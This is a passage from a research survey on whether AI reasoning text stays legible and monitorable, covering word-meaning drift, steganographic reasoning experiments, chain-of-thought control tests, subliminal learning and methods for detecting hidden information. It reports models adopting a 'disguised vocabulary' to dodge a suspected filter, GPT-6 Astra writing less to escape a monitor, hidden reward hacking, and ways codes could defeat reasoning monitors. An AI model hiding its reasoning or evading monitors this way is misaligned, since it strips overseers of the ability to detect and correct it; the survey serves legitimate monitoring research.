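A third possibility is that the words are useless habits. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt somewhat more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. If a model happened to write "illusions" several times alongside a good argument, training would reinforce both the word and the argument. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game.

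Finally, the words could be filler. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens of any kind gives it more computation before it has to answer. A stretch of nonsense might also help a model abandon a failed line of thought, because the earlier text is then further away.

These accounts predict different changes in accuracy when someone edits the strange words and lets the model continue:

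| Explanation | Delete the words | Swap in unrelated words | Swap in a plain-English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | falls | falls | holds |
| Private code | falls | falls | falls |
| Useless habit | holds | holds | holds |
| Filler | falls | holds | holds |

In practice the results would be harder to interpret. A model that has learned to write "illusions" every few lines may do worse without the word simply because the text then differs from what it learned to produce. The explanations can also apply at different times, as 1a3orn points out, so a word might begin as an accident and later become useful.

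The frequency of "marinade" is evidence against deliberate concealment. A model using strange words to hide its reasoning should use them most when someone might be checking on it. But "marinade" was less common in the tests for scheming, at 6,943 times its frequency in ordinary text, than on science questions, at 8,344 times.

When o3 was given a string of words it often uses and told to think until it understood them, it tried acronyms, synonyms and simple ciphers. It then got stuck in a loop, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times, and never connected the loop with the question. This is further evidence that the words have no meaning o3 can report. Schoen objects that a model may be able to use words in its reasoning that it can't explain when they appear in a question.

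Different words probably have different explanations. The long loops look like useless habits, and Schoen agrees that most of them are useless. "Watchers might check" looks like shorthand, because it makes a claim about the situation and would have no subject without "watchers".

Shorthand in a model's reasoning may not save tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty for length. On long logic puzzles, the model's reasoning gradually loses verbs and spaces, and it shortens animal names such as "Dog" to "Dg", even though "Dog" is one token in its vocabulary and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while the same passage with the words written out took 89. The model also sometimes uses the wrong one of two Chinese characters pronounced *dào*, a typical mistake for people who type Chinese by sound. Both habits most likely come from hurried human notes in the training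 data, since a code shaped by training for brevity would be shorter.

Models have deliberately disguised their wording at least once, though in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes several copies of the model that a faulty setup had placed in the same working directory, where they began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping the processes, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

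### Filler and corrupted reasoning

Filler can help a model that has learned to use it. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a meaningless "pause" token and made them write several before answering. Accuracy rose on most tasks when the pauses were part of the training from the start. GPT-5's reasoning sometimes contained long series of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16. The dots might be filler or just another habit.

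Training models on corrupted reasoning is another way to separate computation from meaning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems about things like the number of organs in a manatee. The quantities each problem required were known, so a program could check every step of a model's written reasoning, or trace. The models trained on problems that took up to 15 operations and were tested on both these and harder ones. Some of the models learned from corrupted traces.

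| Traces used in training | Accuracy, 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 20 operations (%) | Accuracy, 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

On hard problems, the models that learned from another problem's traces did little better than a model that always answered zero, which would score about 15%. Over the whole range of training problems, they got 82% right, although every trace they wrote was about something else. The model with no traces got 88%, so the result does not support the idea that traces work as filler, helping only by giving the model more tokens and so more computation. However, the models with unrelated traces also had to learn to write them, which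 may have used up some of their capacity.

Scrambled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 15-operation problems three times as often as the model with no traces, although none of its traces passed the checks. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the later steps were intact, so the benefit could have come from either. A model can use text that a person would dismiss as noise, as was also true of the garbled passages that Duan and colleagues studied.

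Readable traces could mislead as well. Among the correct answers from the model trained only on correct traces, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were well formed and had no arithmetic errors, but they used the wrong quantity at some step, which a reader could discover only by going back to the problem. These models have 124 million parameters and learned by imitation, so Puduppully and colleagues don't extend the percentages to large reasoning models. But reasoning can evidently become less reliable on harder problems while its wording stays normal.

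### The R1 study and its correction

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the best-known survey of unreadable reasoning, used GPT-4o to grade the legibility of reasoning from 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a Qwen reasoning model) often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave clear final answers. Claude models' reasoning was much more legible. Reasoning became less legible as questions got harder. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text contributed to correct answers.

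Many companies host models with public weights, such as R1, and a misconfigured server can make a model produce gibberish. In 2026, an independent researcher reran the R1 part of the study with Jose's code but a different provider. Both runs used 100 difficult science questions, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three responses to each.

| R1's responses | Original provider | New provider |
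|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Illegibility score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With 300 responses, the small increase in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the drop in incorrect ones is harder to explain that way. The difference was largest on questions whose original responses averaged 7 or more for illegibility, where 78% of the original responses were wrong, compared with 48% of the new provider's. The gibberish was therefore not a sign of more powerful reasoning. The original provider had most likely set the model up badly, but the researcher could not check against an official version because DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1.

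Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that the grader had scored some text too highly when it was legible but hard to follow. This problem is common because studies don't agree on what legibility is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies use an AI judge and others ask people, and that reasoning can read smoothly while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in.

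The claim that R1's reasoning is often illegible no longer holds. No one disputed that Claude's reasoning was more legible. The results for QwQ may also hold, since Jose thought, without much confidence, that they depended less on the provider. The rerun didn't include R1-Zero, but DeepSeek itself had reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

Jose still finds it interesting that models make some use of illegible text. A model might benefit somewhat from gibberish even if clear reasoning would have helped it more. But the 53% figure is weak evidence for this, because cutting the reasoning short also removes any clear steps that would have come later. In another test, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller still cited the study as evidence that nonsensical text is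 useful to models and didn't mention the correction.

### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that words will change meaning under outcome-based reinforcement learning unless developers act to prevent it. R1-Zero was trained without such protection, and its reasoning became hard to read. DeepSeek then trained R1 on readable examples. Meta reported something similar about its coding model, CWM. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can become more common later if some attempts containing it succeed.

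On this view, polished reasoning is a reason to ask whether the developer trained on the reasoning text, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic directly rewarded the reasoning of its earlier models, and some of the reasoning of several later ones reached the grader by accident. Claude's clear English is therefore poor evidence of how a model's reasoning would read without such training.

The researcher who reran the R1 experiment thinks that o3 is the exception. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3, so strong reasoning can't require o3's vocabulary. In this account, the clarity of a model's reasoning depends largely on the text it starts from, and a model that begins reinforcement learning with clear reasoning tends to keep it. 1a3orn adds that a model has little need to invent fine distinctions because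 English already has them, such as "robust" versus "reasonable" plans, and cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has.

OpenAI released a few samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training. Loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in these samples than in the final model's reasoning, so safety training seems to have caused most of them, which Schoen had not expected. But "watchers" and "scoreboard" had already changed meaning in the early samples. Schoen therefore treats the loops as a side effect of safety training and the changes of meaning as a product of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

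The other researcher points out that even the early samples are harder to read than the reasoning of other companies' models. The safety training for o3 also included imitation of chosen reasoning text. This put pressure on the wording but made it worse, so we can't assume that such pressure explains the clear reasoning of other models.

The two sides disagree about whether ordinary words keep their meaning. Neither thinks that the loops contribute much to the reasoning or that models are inventing a language from nothing. The case that words keep their meaning in other companies' models rests largely on people reading samples of the models' reasoning. Those readers would notice "vantage illusions parted" but could easily miss a changed meaning in an ordinary word like "scoreboard". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the changed meanings by comparing many uses of a word at several stages of training,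 which requires access to the developer's own records. Until other companies do the same, the absence of strange words shows little either way about whether meanings have changed.

The small experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen suggest that drift may also depend on the task. If so, it is probably most likely where a model is learning to do something no earlier model could do. Developers can penalize odd wording, but a model may then learn a code that escapes the penalty.

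### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a document describing tests of the model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them and were more common where the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages always counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. A reader who knows both languages can follow the text as long as the words keep their usual meaning.

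Claude's reasoning is not always as clear as its reputation suggests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It was often telegraphic or full of jargon, and in rare cases a passage was almost completely illegible. People who tried the model before its release also found some of what it wrote to them hard to follow. Users have complained about Claude's prose more widely, and someone has built a translator from "Claudish" into English that turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

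This dense writing is more like shorthand than a code, because a reader who knows the subject can usually recover the meaning. It also didn't make Mythos 5 better at hiding its intentions. The model generally did worse than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in tests that involved hiding them from a monitor that read its reasoning.

The main difficulty with GPT-6 Astra is what its reasoning leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was present, it sometimes wrote much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. It can also do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure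 on the reasoning text, and is still looking for the cause.

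## Reasoning hidden inside innocent text

A model that leaves its plans out of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does, is limited to plans it can make without writing them down. Steganographic reasoning, in which a model writes out every step inside text that seems to be about something else, would remove that limit. Steganographic reasoning is easy to confuse with three other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example | Looks innocent | Text carries the computation |
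|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasoning | A user hints that the answer is B. The model picks B because of the hint, but writes an argument about chemistry. | yes | no |
| Openly unreadable reasoning | A model adds up a bill in symbols that no reader can follow. | no | yes |
| Hidden message | A model is given the total, 47, and words a note about gardening so that a partner can recover the number. | yes | no |
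| Steganographic reasoning | A model adds up the bill while writing about gardening. It records each subtotal in the text and reads it back to get the next one. | yes | yes |

The difference matters for an argument about monitoring set out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026). Some tasks take too many steps for a model to complete without writing, so if the steps are missing from its text, the model isn't doing the task. Steganographic reasoning would defeat this argument, but nobody has yet observed it in a model in public use. Unreadable reasoning wouldn't defeat the argument, because a monitor can flag whatever it can't read. Nor would a hidden message, because the model must have worked out its contents somewhere.

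### Substitutes for penalized words

Developers have reasons to train some kinds of language out of a model's reasoning, for instance because customers see it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what such training does to the reasoning itself. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of the form

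reward = task score − penalty for banned strings in the reasoning

They chose tasks in which the banned strings normally carry information the model needs, so that simply dropping them would cost it accuracy.

In the first task, a small Qwen model had to multiply pairs of numbers such as 234 and 789. When the researchers banned the usual multiplication sign, the model wrote the operation as a word. When they banned a longer list of terms, it switched to another symbol. When they banned about 70 terms, it used a near-copy of the original sign that wasn't on the list. All of these substitutes still mean "multiply", and a person would hardly notice the last one.

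In the second task, the model was told which side of a coin started face up and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it had to name the final side. The names of the two sides were banned. Successful runs replaced them with two letters that had no ordinary connection to the sides, and different runs ended up with different letters.

Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on the letters. They wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using the same letter for the first flip in every problem. Accuracy on 320 problems fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other, but stayed at 98% when they wrote the same opening without a letter. A fixed letter is wrong in about half the problems, and in this task an early error about the side makes the final side wrong too. A model that relied completely on the letters would therefore score about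 50%, so this one relied on them almost completely.

For the third task, they trained a larger model to answer questions about what the characters in a story know or believe, and penalized it for writing the characters' names. The test stories included names that never appeared in training. The model used those names less too, replacing them with nicknames, initials and general nouns almost as soon as the penalties started. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly level. It had evidently learned to replace names in general, since it couldn't have memorized a substitute for a name it had never been penalized for.

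The evidence that the substitutes carry information is weaker here, because the researchers didn't repeat the fixed-letter test. They point instead to the scores, which dipped when names had almost vanished and recovered as substitutes took over. Some substitutes look more like confusion. In one sample, the model mistook "Mixology", the subject of the story, for a person's name and wrote several paragraphs about who this might be. The model also never stopped using names entirely, and its use of them settled at an intermediate level.

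Early versions of this experiment showed that a prompt can easily suggest a substitute. The model was instructed to give its final answer in lower case. It began to write the characters' names in lower case too, which avoided a penalty that applied only to exact matches.

All of this falls far short of full concealment. A program that searched for fixed strings applied the penalty. A person reading the coin problems would see a numbered list of flips, each followed by one of two letters, and could work out what the letters stand for in a few seconds. Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because they define the term relative to a particular monitor, and a synonym could get past theirs. Schulz and colleagues don't count it as steganographic because they require the text to look as if it is about another topic.

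Even this simple code was hard for the model to find. Only one of three final runs on the coin task succeeded, although the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when they suggested a substitution in the prompt or mixed ready-made successful answers into its training.

Penalties on a model's written reasoning can also remove words from it without other words replacing them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the model's written thoughts. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward through a trick instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the solutions, while words about hacking fell by 61% in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure,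 the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant.

The Gemini figures don't show that the missing reasoning was hidden in the remaining text, because a model that has practised a trick for long enough may no longer need to write about it.

A small amount of such pressure may do little harm. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded reasoning text while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that this made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading reasoning text.

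### Computing and concealing at the same time

Hidden messages and openly unreadable reasoning both emerged in earlier experiments that trained models against a monitor. Steganographic reasoning combines the two skills, so it might emerge just as easily. Schulz and colleagues tested this by trying to teach models all three.

The models had to answer an ordinary request while carrying out an unrelated computation, and to record each intermediate result in the answer's form. The researchers turned off the models' private reasoning and used only the visible answer, because models have limited control over their reasoning text and might fail for that reason alone. GPT-5-mini, the monitor, rated how suspicious each answer looked. In the hidden-message condition, the models received the values and only had to record them.

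One of the hidden computations was a running sum. A language model can in principle compute such a sum internally, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the text. The researchers therefore added a shell game, in which the model follows a ball under five cups while someone rearranges them. According to a standard conjecture in computer science, a model of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves.

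The first method was to explain the recording rule in the prompt and give worked examples. Eight leading models tried sequences of ten steps. Several could accurately pass on values they were given without looking suspicious, but when the models also had to compute the values, the first few were right and the rest were no better than guesses. The models probably worked out the first few steps internally and then wrote them down, which is hiding a message rather than using the text to reason. No model did better on the shell game with concealed reasoning than with no reasoning, and giving GPT-5.5 more examples didn't help.

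The next experiment used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on a five-step task with two possible values at each step. The model learned unreadable reasoning almost at once and hidden messages within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values correctly. Getting the first two values right and guessing the other three would give 70%, and the model's accuracy was near chance from the third value on. It did no better when it could design its own recording rule.

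Reinforcement learning can reward a skill only after the model has used it by chance, so Schulz and colleagues trained six models directly on correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each needed to record 95% of the values correctly.

| Model | Sum, hidden message | Sum, steganographic reasoning | Cups, hidden message | Cups, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
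| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Where a model learned steganographic reasoning, it needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much training as for hidden messages. Unreadable reasoning took no more than 200 steps in any model. Some of the failures are weaker evidence than others, because Inkling's run and Qwen's shell game run stopped at twice the budget for messages, and Qwen needed twenty times that budget to learn the sum. The shell game should be a harder computation than the sum, yet most models learned to hide it sooner. It also used a different recording rule, so we can't tell from the table whether the computation or the rule made the difference.

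A model that records the right values might still be computing them internally. To check, the researchers changed one recorded value partway through a model's own text. Beyond the first three or four values, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track. Both reactions suggest that the successful models were rereading the text, although the altered text was also unlike anything they saw in training.

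Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combination is hard because a model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, and steganographic reasoning has to fit both tasks into that pass. A model passing on a hidden message has to choose a sensible next word that also encodes a value it already knows. When it reasons in unreadable symbols, it has to read the last result, work out the next and write it down, but it doesn't have to produce sensible text as well. In the gardening note, the model has to recover the last subtotal from the note's form, add the next item, and encode the result while writing a sensible sentence about tomatoes.

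They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their results fits it poorly. Some of the recording rules used only one value per sentence, which gave the model a whole sentence of tokens to work out the next value, but prompted models still failed. Perhaps the model also has to learn to reason about one thing while writing about another, however many tokens it has.

The main exception fits the hypothesis. In one version, the visible task was to try several ways of packing a bag with items of different weights and report the best. The task doesn't determine which combinations to try, so the model could use those choices for the hidden computation without doing worse on the visible task. GPT-5.5 learned steganographic reasoning here from the prompt alone. It recorded all 24 steps correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it couldn't write anything down.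 The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model went from chance to 100% in about twenty training steps.

A further run used a more realistic reward, which depended only on the final answer to the hidden task. The small model learned nothing from it. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30 and recorded every intermediate value correctly, although the reward didn't depend on them. The recording rule was in its prompt, but the model discovered that following the rule helped it get the answer. Schulz and colleagues point out that the work of AI agents is full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, and advise monitors to watch these choices closely.

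Other tests of prompted models have also been mostly negative. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small benefit from concealed reasoning on a simple task, but Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the benefit probably came from something else. *NEST* (2026) found that current models couldn't sustain hidden reasoning on complex mathematics and arithmetic, though they had some success on a simple counting task.

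These results probably overstate what a model would do without being asked, because the models received instructions and worked examples, and the hidden tasks were far simpler than planning a theft. But frontier models might do better, since the researchers could apply their strongest methods only to models below the frontier, and within each method only the more capable model succeeded. Someone may also find a recording rule that works in any text as easily as the packing choices did, though Schulz and colleagues think this is unlikely.

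### How well models control their reasoning text

Even a model that could reason steganographically in its answers would need enough control over its chain of thought to reason that way there too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this control in March 2026 with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or to avoid certain words.

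Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They usually interpreted the instructions correctly, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. An automatic search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

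Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. That was encouraging, because developers were using more and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

It was higher in September, when OpenAI ran the question-answering part of the same test on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens.

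| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute found the same trend in its own tests, with 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that control fell as reasoning got longer. Low control may not have been universal even in March. In October, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, had more control than any current model.

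OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) finds that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. This seems to contradict the OLMo result, but that came from one small model trained on one subject. The effect of reinforcement learning presumably depends on what the training rewards and what the model could do beforehand.

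The same study also finds that a model tends to reason better without writing anything down if its base model, the version trained only to predict text, has lower perplexity on ordinary text. Some changes in a model's design improve this unwritten reasoning too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading developer to publish its figures. OpenAI expects lower perplexity and these design changes to make models harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

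Astra shows how far the second trend has gone. The AI Security Institute measured mathematics problems by how long they take a human, and estimated the length at which a model solves half of them without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do half an hour's work internally has less need to hide reasoning in its text.

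A model can also control the wording of its reasoning without hiding a computation inside innocent text, which is called steganographic reasoning, although the two can look alike. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described a quiet room with a wooden desk and a mug, and its answer was correct. The question only required Astra to remember a name, so the description of the room probably played no part in producing the answer.

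A better test uses problems that the model can't solve without writing. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly while doing unrelated software work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and its actions noticed the mathematics every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't reason steganographically. However, OpenAI only told Astra to hide the work and didn't train it to do so. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, prompting was the weakest method, and some models that might have failed with a prompt succeeded after training.

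### Subliminal learning

In steganographic reasoning, a model has to read the hidden information back from the text. Text can also change a model that trains on it without decoding anything, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards, although nothing in the numbers refers to owls. The effect disappeared when the student came from an unrelated family of models.

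A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ, and that learning to love owls has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·d, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

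step = η × Jᵀ·J·d

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change d, entry by entry, and adding up shows whether the two point the same way:

d · step = η × ‖J·d‖²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's other traits. The calculation needs the same J for both models, which holds only because they share their starting weights. If the student started from different weights, there would be no reason to expect the two changes to point in similar directions. The calculation also covers only one small step, so experiments are needed to show that the effect persists over the many steps of real training.

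Any person or model with the codebook can read a code based on the choice between "big" and "large", but the number sequences have no such codebook. Whatever they carry is spread thinly over thousands of examples and takes effect through the student's own weights. Cloud and colleagues found that training a model on the sequences passed on the trait, but showing them to a model in its prompt did not.

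Filtering the data for meaning is therefore a poor defence, since there may be no suspicious examples to remove. Training a student from a different model family should work much better. The calculation above doesn't apply to natural language autoencoders. Both halves start as copies of one model, but the reconstructor doesn't learn to imitate the verbalizer.

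## Testing whether a text works through its meaning

Nobody reading the number sequences from the subliminal learning experiments could have guessed that they would make a model favour owls. So a test of whether a text works through its meaning has to measure the text's effect. Most such tests change the text or its reader and check how much of the effect remains.

### Paraphrase and translation

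The paraphrase test compares a text with a rewritten version that has the same meaning. Suppose that a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly with no added text and 80% with an optimized one (all the numbers in this example are invented). The share of the effect that survives a paraphrase is

surviving share = (accuracy with paraphrase − accuracy with no text) / (accuracy with original − accuracy with no text)

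If the paraphrase gives 76%, the share is 36/40, or 90%, and the effect depends very little on the exact wording. If it gives 45%, the share is 5/40, or 12.5%.

The questions should be new, because the search selected the original text, but not the paraphrase, for its score on the old ones. There should also be many of them. With only 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so a drop to 76% could be due to chance.

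Even if a high share of the effect survives paraphrase, a person might not have been able to predict it, because paraphrase also preserves a code hidden in the choice of facts, such as a verbalizer naming the wrong king. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that signals in the pattern of ideas survive ordinary paraphrase better than signals in keywords do.

A low share is ambiguous too, because the paraphrase may have lost content. "Give the answer in whole metres, rounded down" can turn into "Give a rounded answer in metres", and the model will then get some questions wrong for a reason any reader would understand. GPT-4's guess at the soil instruction also lost content, the number two.

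The control is a text known to work through its meaning, such as instructions of similar length and detail that a person wrote without any search. The same paraphraser rewrites them, and any loss of accuracy shows how much damage it normally does. The paraphraser might still have left something out of the optimized text in particular, so a second check is to list the missing points and put them back in new words.

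| Text given to the model | Accuracy if the paraphrase lost content | Accuracy if the exact wording mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized text | 80% | 80% |
| Its paraphrase | 45% | 45% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78% | 78% |
| Their paraphrase | 52% | 75% |
| Paraphrase of the optimized text, missing points restored | 76% | 47% |

Making several paraphrases also helps. If ten of them score between 44% and 78%, a researcher can look for a detail from the original that only the high-scoring ones keep.

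Translation changes the wording more thoroughly, but the target model may be worse at the other language, so the ordinary instructions need translating as well.

### Moving, removing and replacing parts

Shuffling a text tests whether its order matters. Reordering a list of independent instructions shouldn't change their effect, so a large drop in effectiveness suggests that the order carried a signal. Shuffling individual words destroys most of the grammar, so a text that works through its sentences should become less effective. If it doesn't, a few keywords may be enough to produce the effect. Models differ greatly in their sensitivity to word order, as the evil twins showed, so a shuffled text needs comparing with an ordinary text shuffled in the same way.

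Deleting parts of a text shows which parts produce its effect. If removing one sentence takes accuracy from 80% to 45%, a reader can ask whether a person would have expected that sentence to matter. This test gave a clear answer for the eight sections of the liar puzzle prompt. Deletion fails when a text is redundant. If a prompt states the same rule twice, removing either statement may leave accuracy at 79%, even though removing both would lower it to 46%. A deletion can also lower accuracy just because the remaining text is broken in a way the model has rarely seen.

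Another test changes the meaning while changing as little of the wording as possible. Suppose the optimized text includes "Round every answer down". Replacing "down" with "up" should raise the answer by one unit on exactly those questions where rounding makes a difference. Replacing "down" with "downwards" should change nothing. If both predictions hold, the model is using the word in its ordinary sense.

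The tester has to write down a specific prediction beforehand. A drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence because almost any edit can disrupt a text that depends on its exact tokens. Even a specific prediction may come true for a shallow reason, as when a model writes "mouse" only because someone inserted the word. And a successful edit tests only the part that changed, so the rest of the text could still contain a hidden signal.

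### Other readers and internal states

A fresh reader is a model that took no part in the training. If a text helps the fresh reader as much as it helps the original reader, its effect doesn't depend on a private convention between the trained models. The pair of translators that used "punk" for "child" would have failed this test with any ordinary English-to-German translator as the fresh reader.

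The comparison is only fair if the two readers are about equally capable. A weaker model may fail to follow a correct but difficult argument, which would make the argument look like a code. A successful result can also mislead, because two language models may respond to a phrase in the same way when no person would. "Thought process:" fooled graders from several companies, so testing it on a fresh grader would not have revealed the problem.

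Asking people avoids that problem, and it comes closest to the definition of a legible text. People who haven't seen the results read the text and predict what the model will do. They also need to make predictions without the text, since they may guess well from the task alone. If they are right 65% of the time without it and 70% with it, they have learned very little from the text. People may also predict poorly even when a text works through its meaning, because they don't know the subject or because they understand an instruction but wrongly expect the model to obey it. Mixing ordinary instructions with known effects in with the optimized texts would show how often this happens.

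Finally, researchers can compare the model's internal activations on a text and on its paraphrase, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find particular information in them. If the two texts produce nearly the same activations at the point where the model answers, the model is probably treating them alike. But a difference in activations, or information that a probe finds, may have no effect on the output, as with the evil twins, so researchers also have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

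Probe results are also hard to compare before and after training. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that then wrote more often that it was being tested. Probes couldn't show whether the model had become better at recognizing tests or only mentioned them more often, because training had shifted its activations in general and the researchers couldn't separate that shift from a change in what the model recognized.

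### Measuring hidden information by its usefulness

A formal definition from 2026 is based on the fresh reader. The classical definition of steganography compares a message with a known distribution of innocent messages. This doesn't work for a model's reasoning, because to collect innocent examples we would already have to know which ones are innocent. Checking for odd wording is a poor substitute, since odd text can be harmless and a good code looks normal.

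Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, look at what readers can do with the text instead. A receiver may know the code, and a sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with the text Z and without it. For each of them, the usable information in Z is

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

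where U is the best score that this kind of reader can achieve on average, for instance its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers, and dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalized version:

gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

normalized gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

If the text takes the receiver from 40% to 80% and the sentinel from 40% to 50% (invented numbers), the gains are 40 and 10 points. The gap is 30 points and the normalized gap is 30/40, or 0.75, so three quarters of the receiver's gain doesn't carry over to the sentinel.

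They tested the measure on Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip task, with models trained to use code words for heads and tails. One model always wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third had no code words. Each model served as the receiver for its own reasoning, and another model served as the sentinel. Both had to answer without reasoning first.

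| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.70 |
| none | none | 0.01 |

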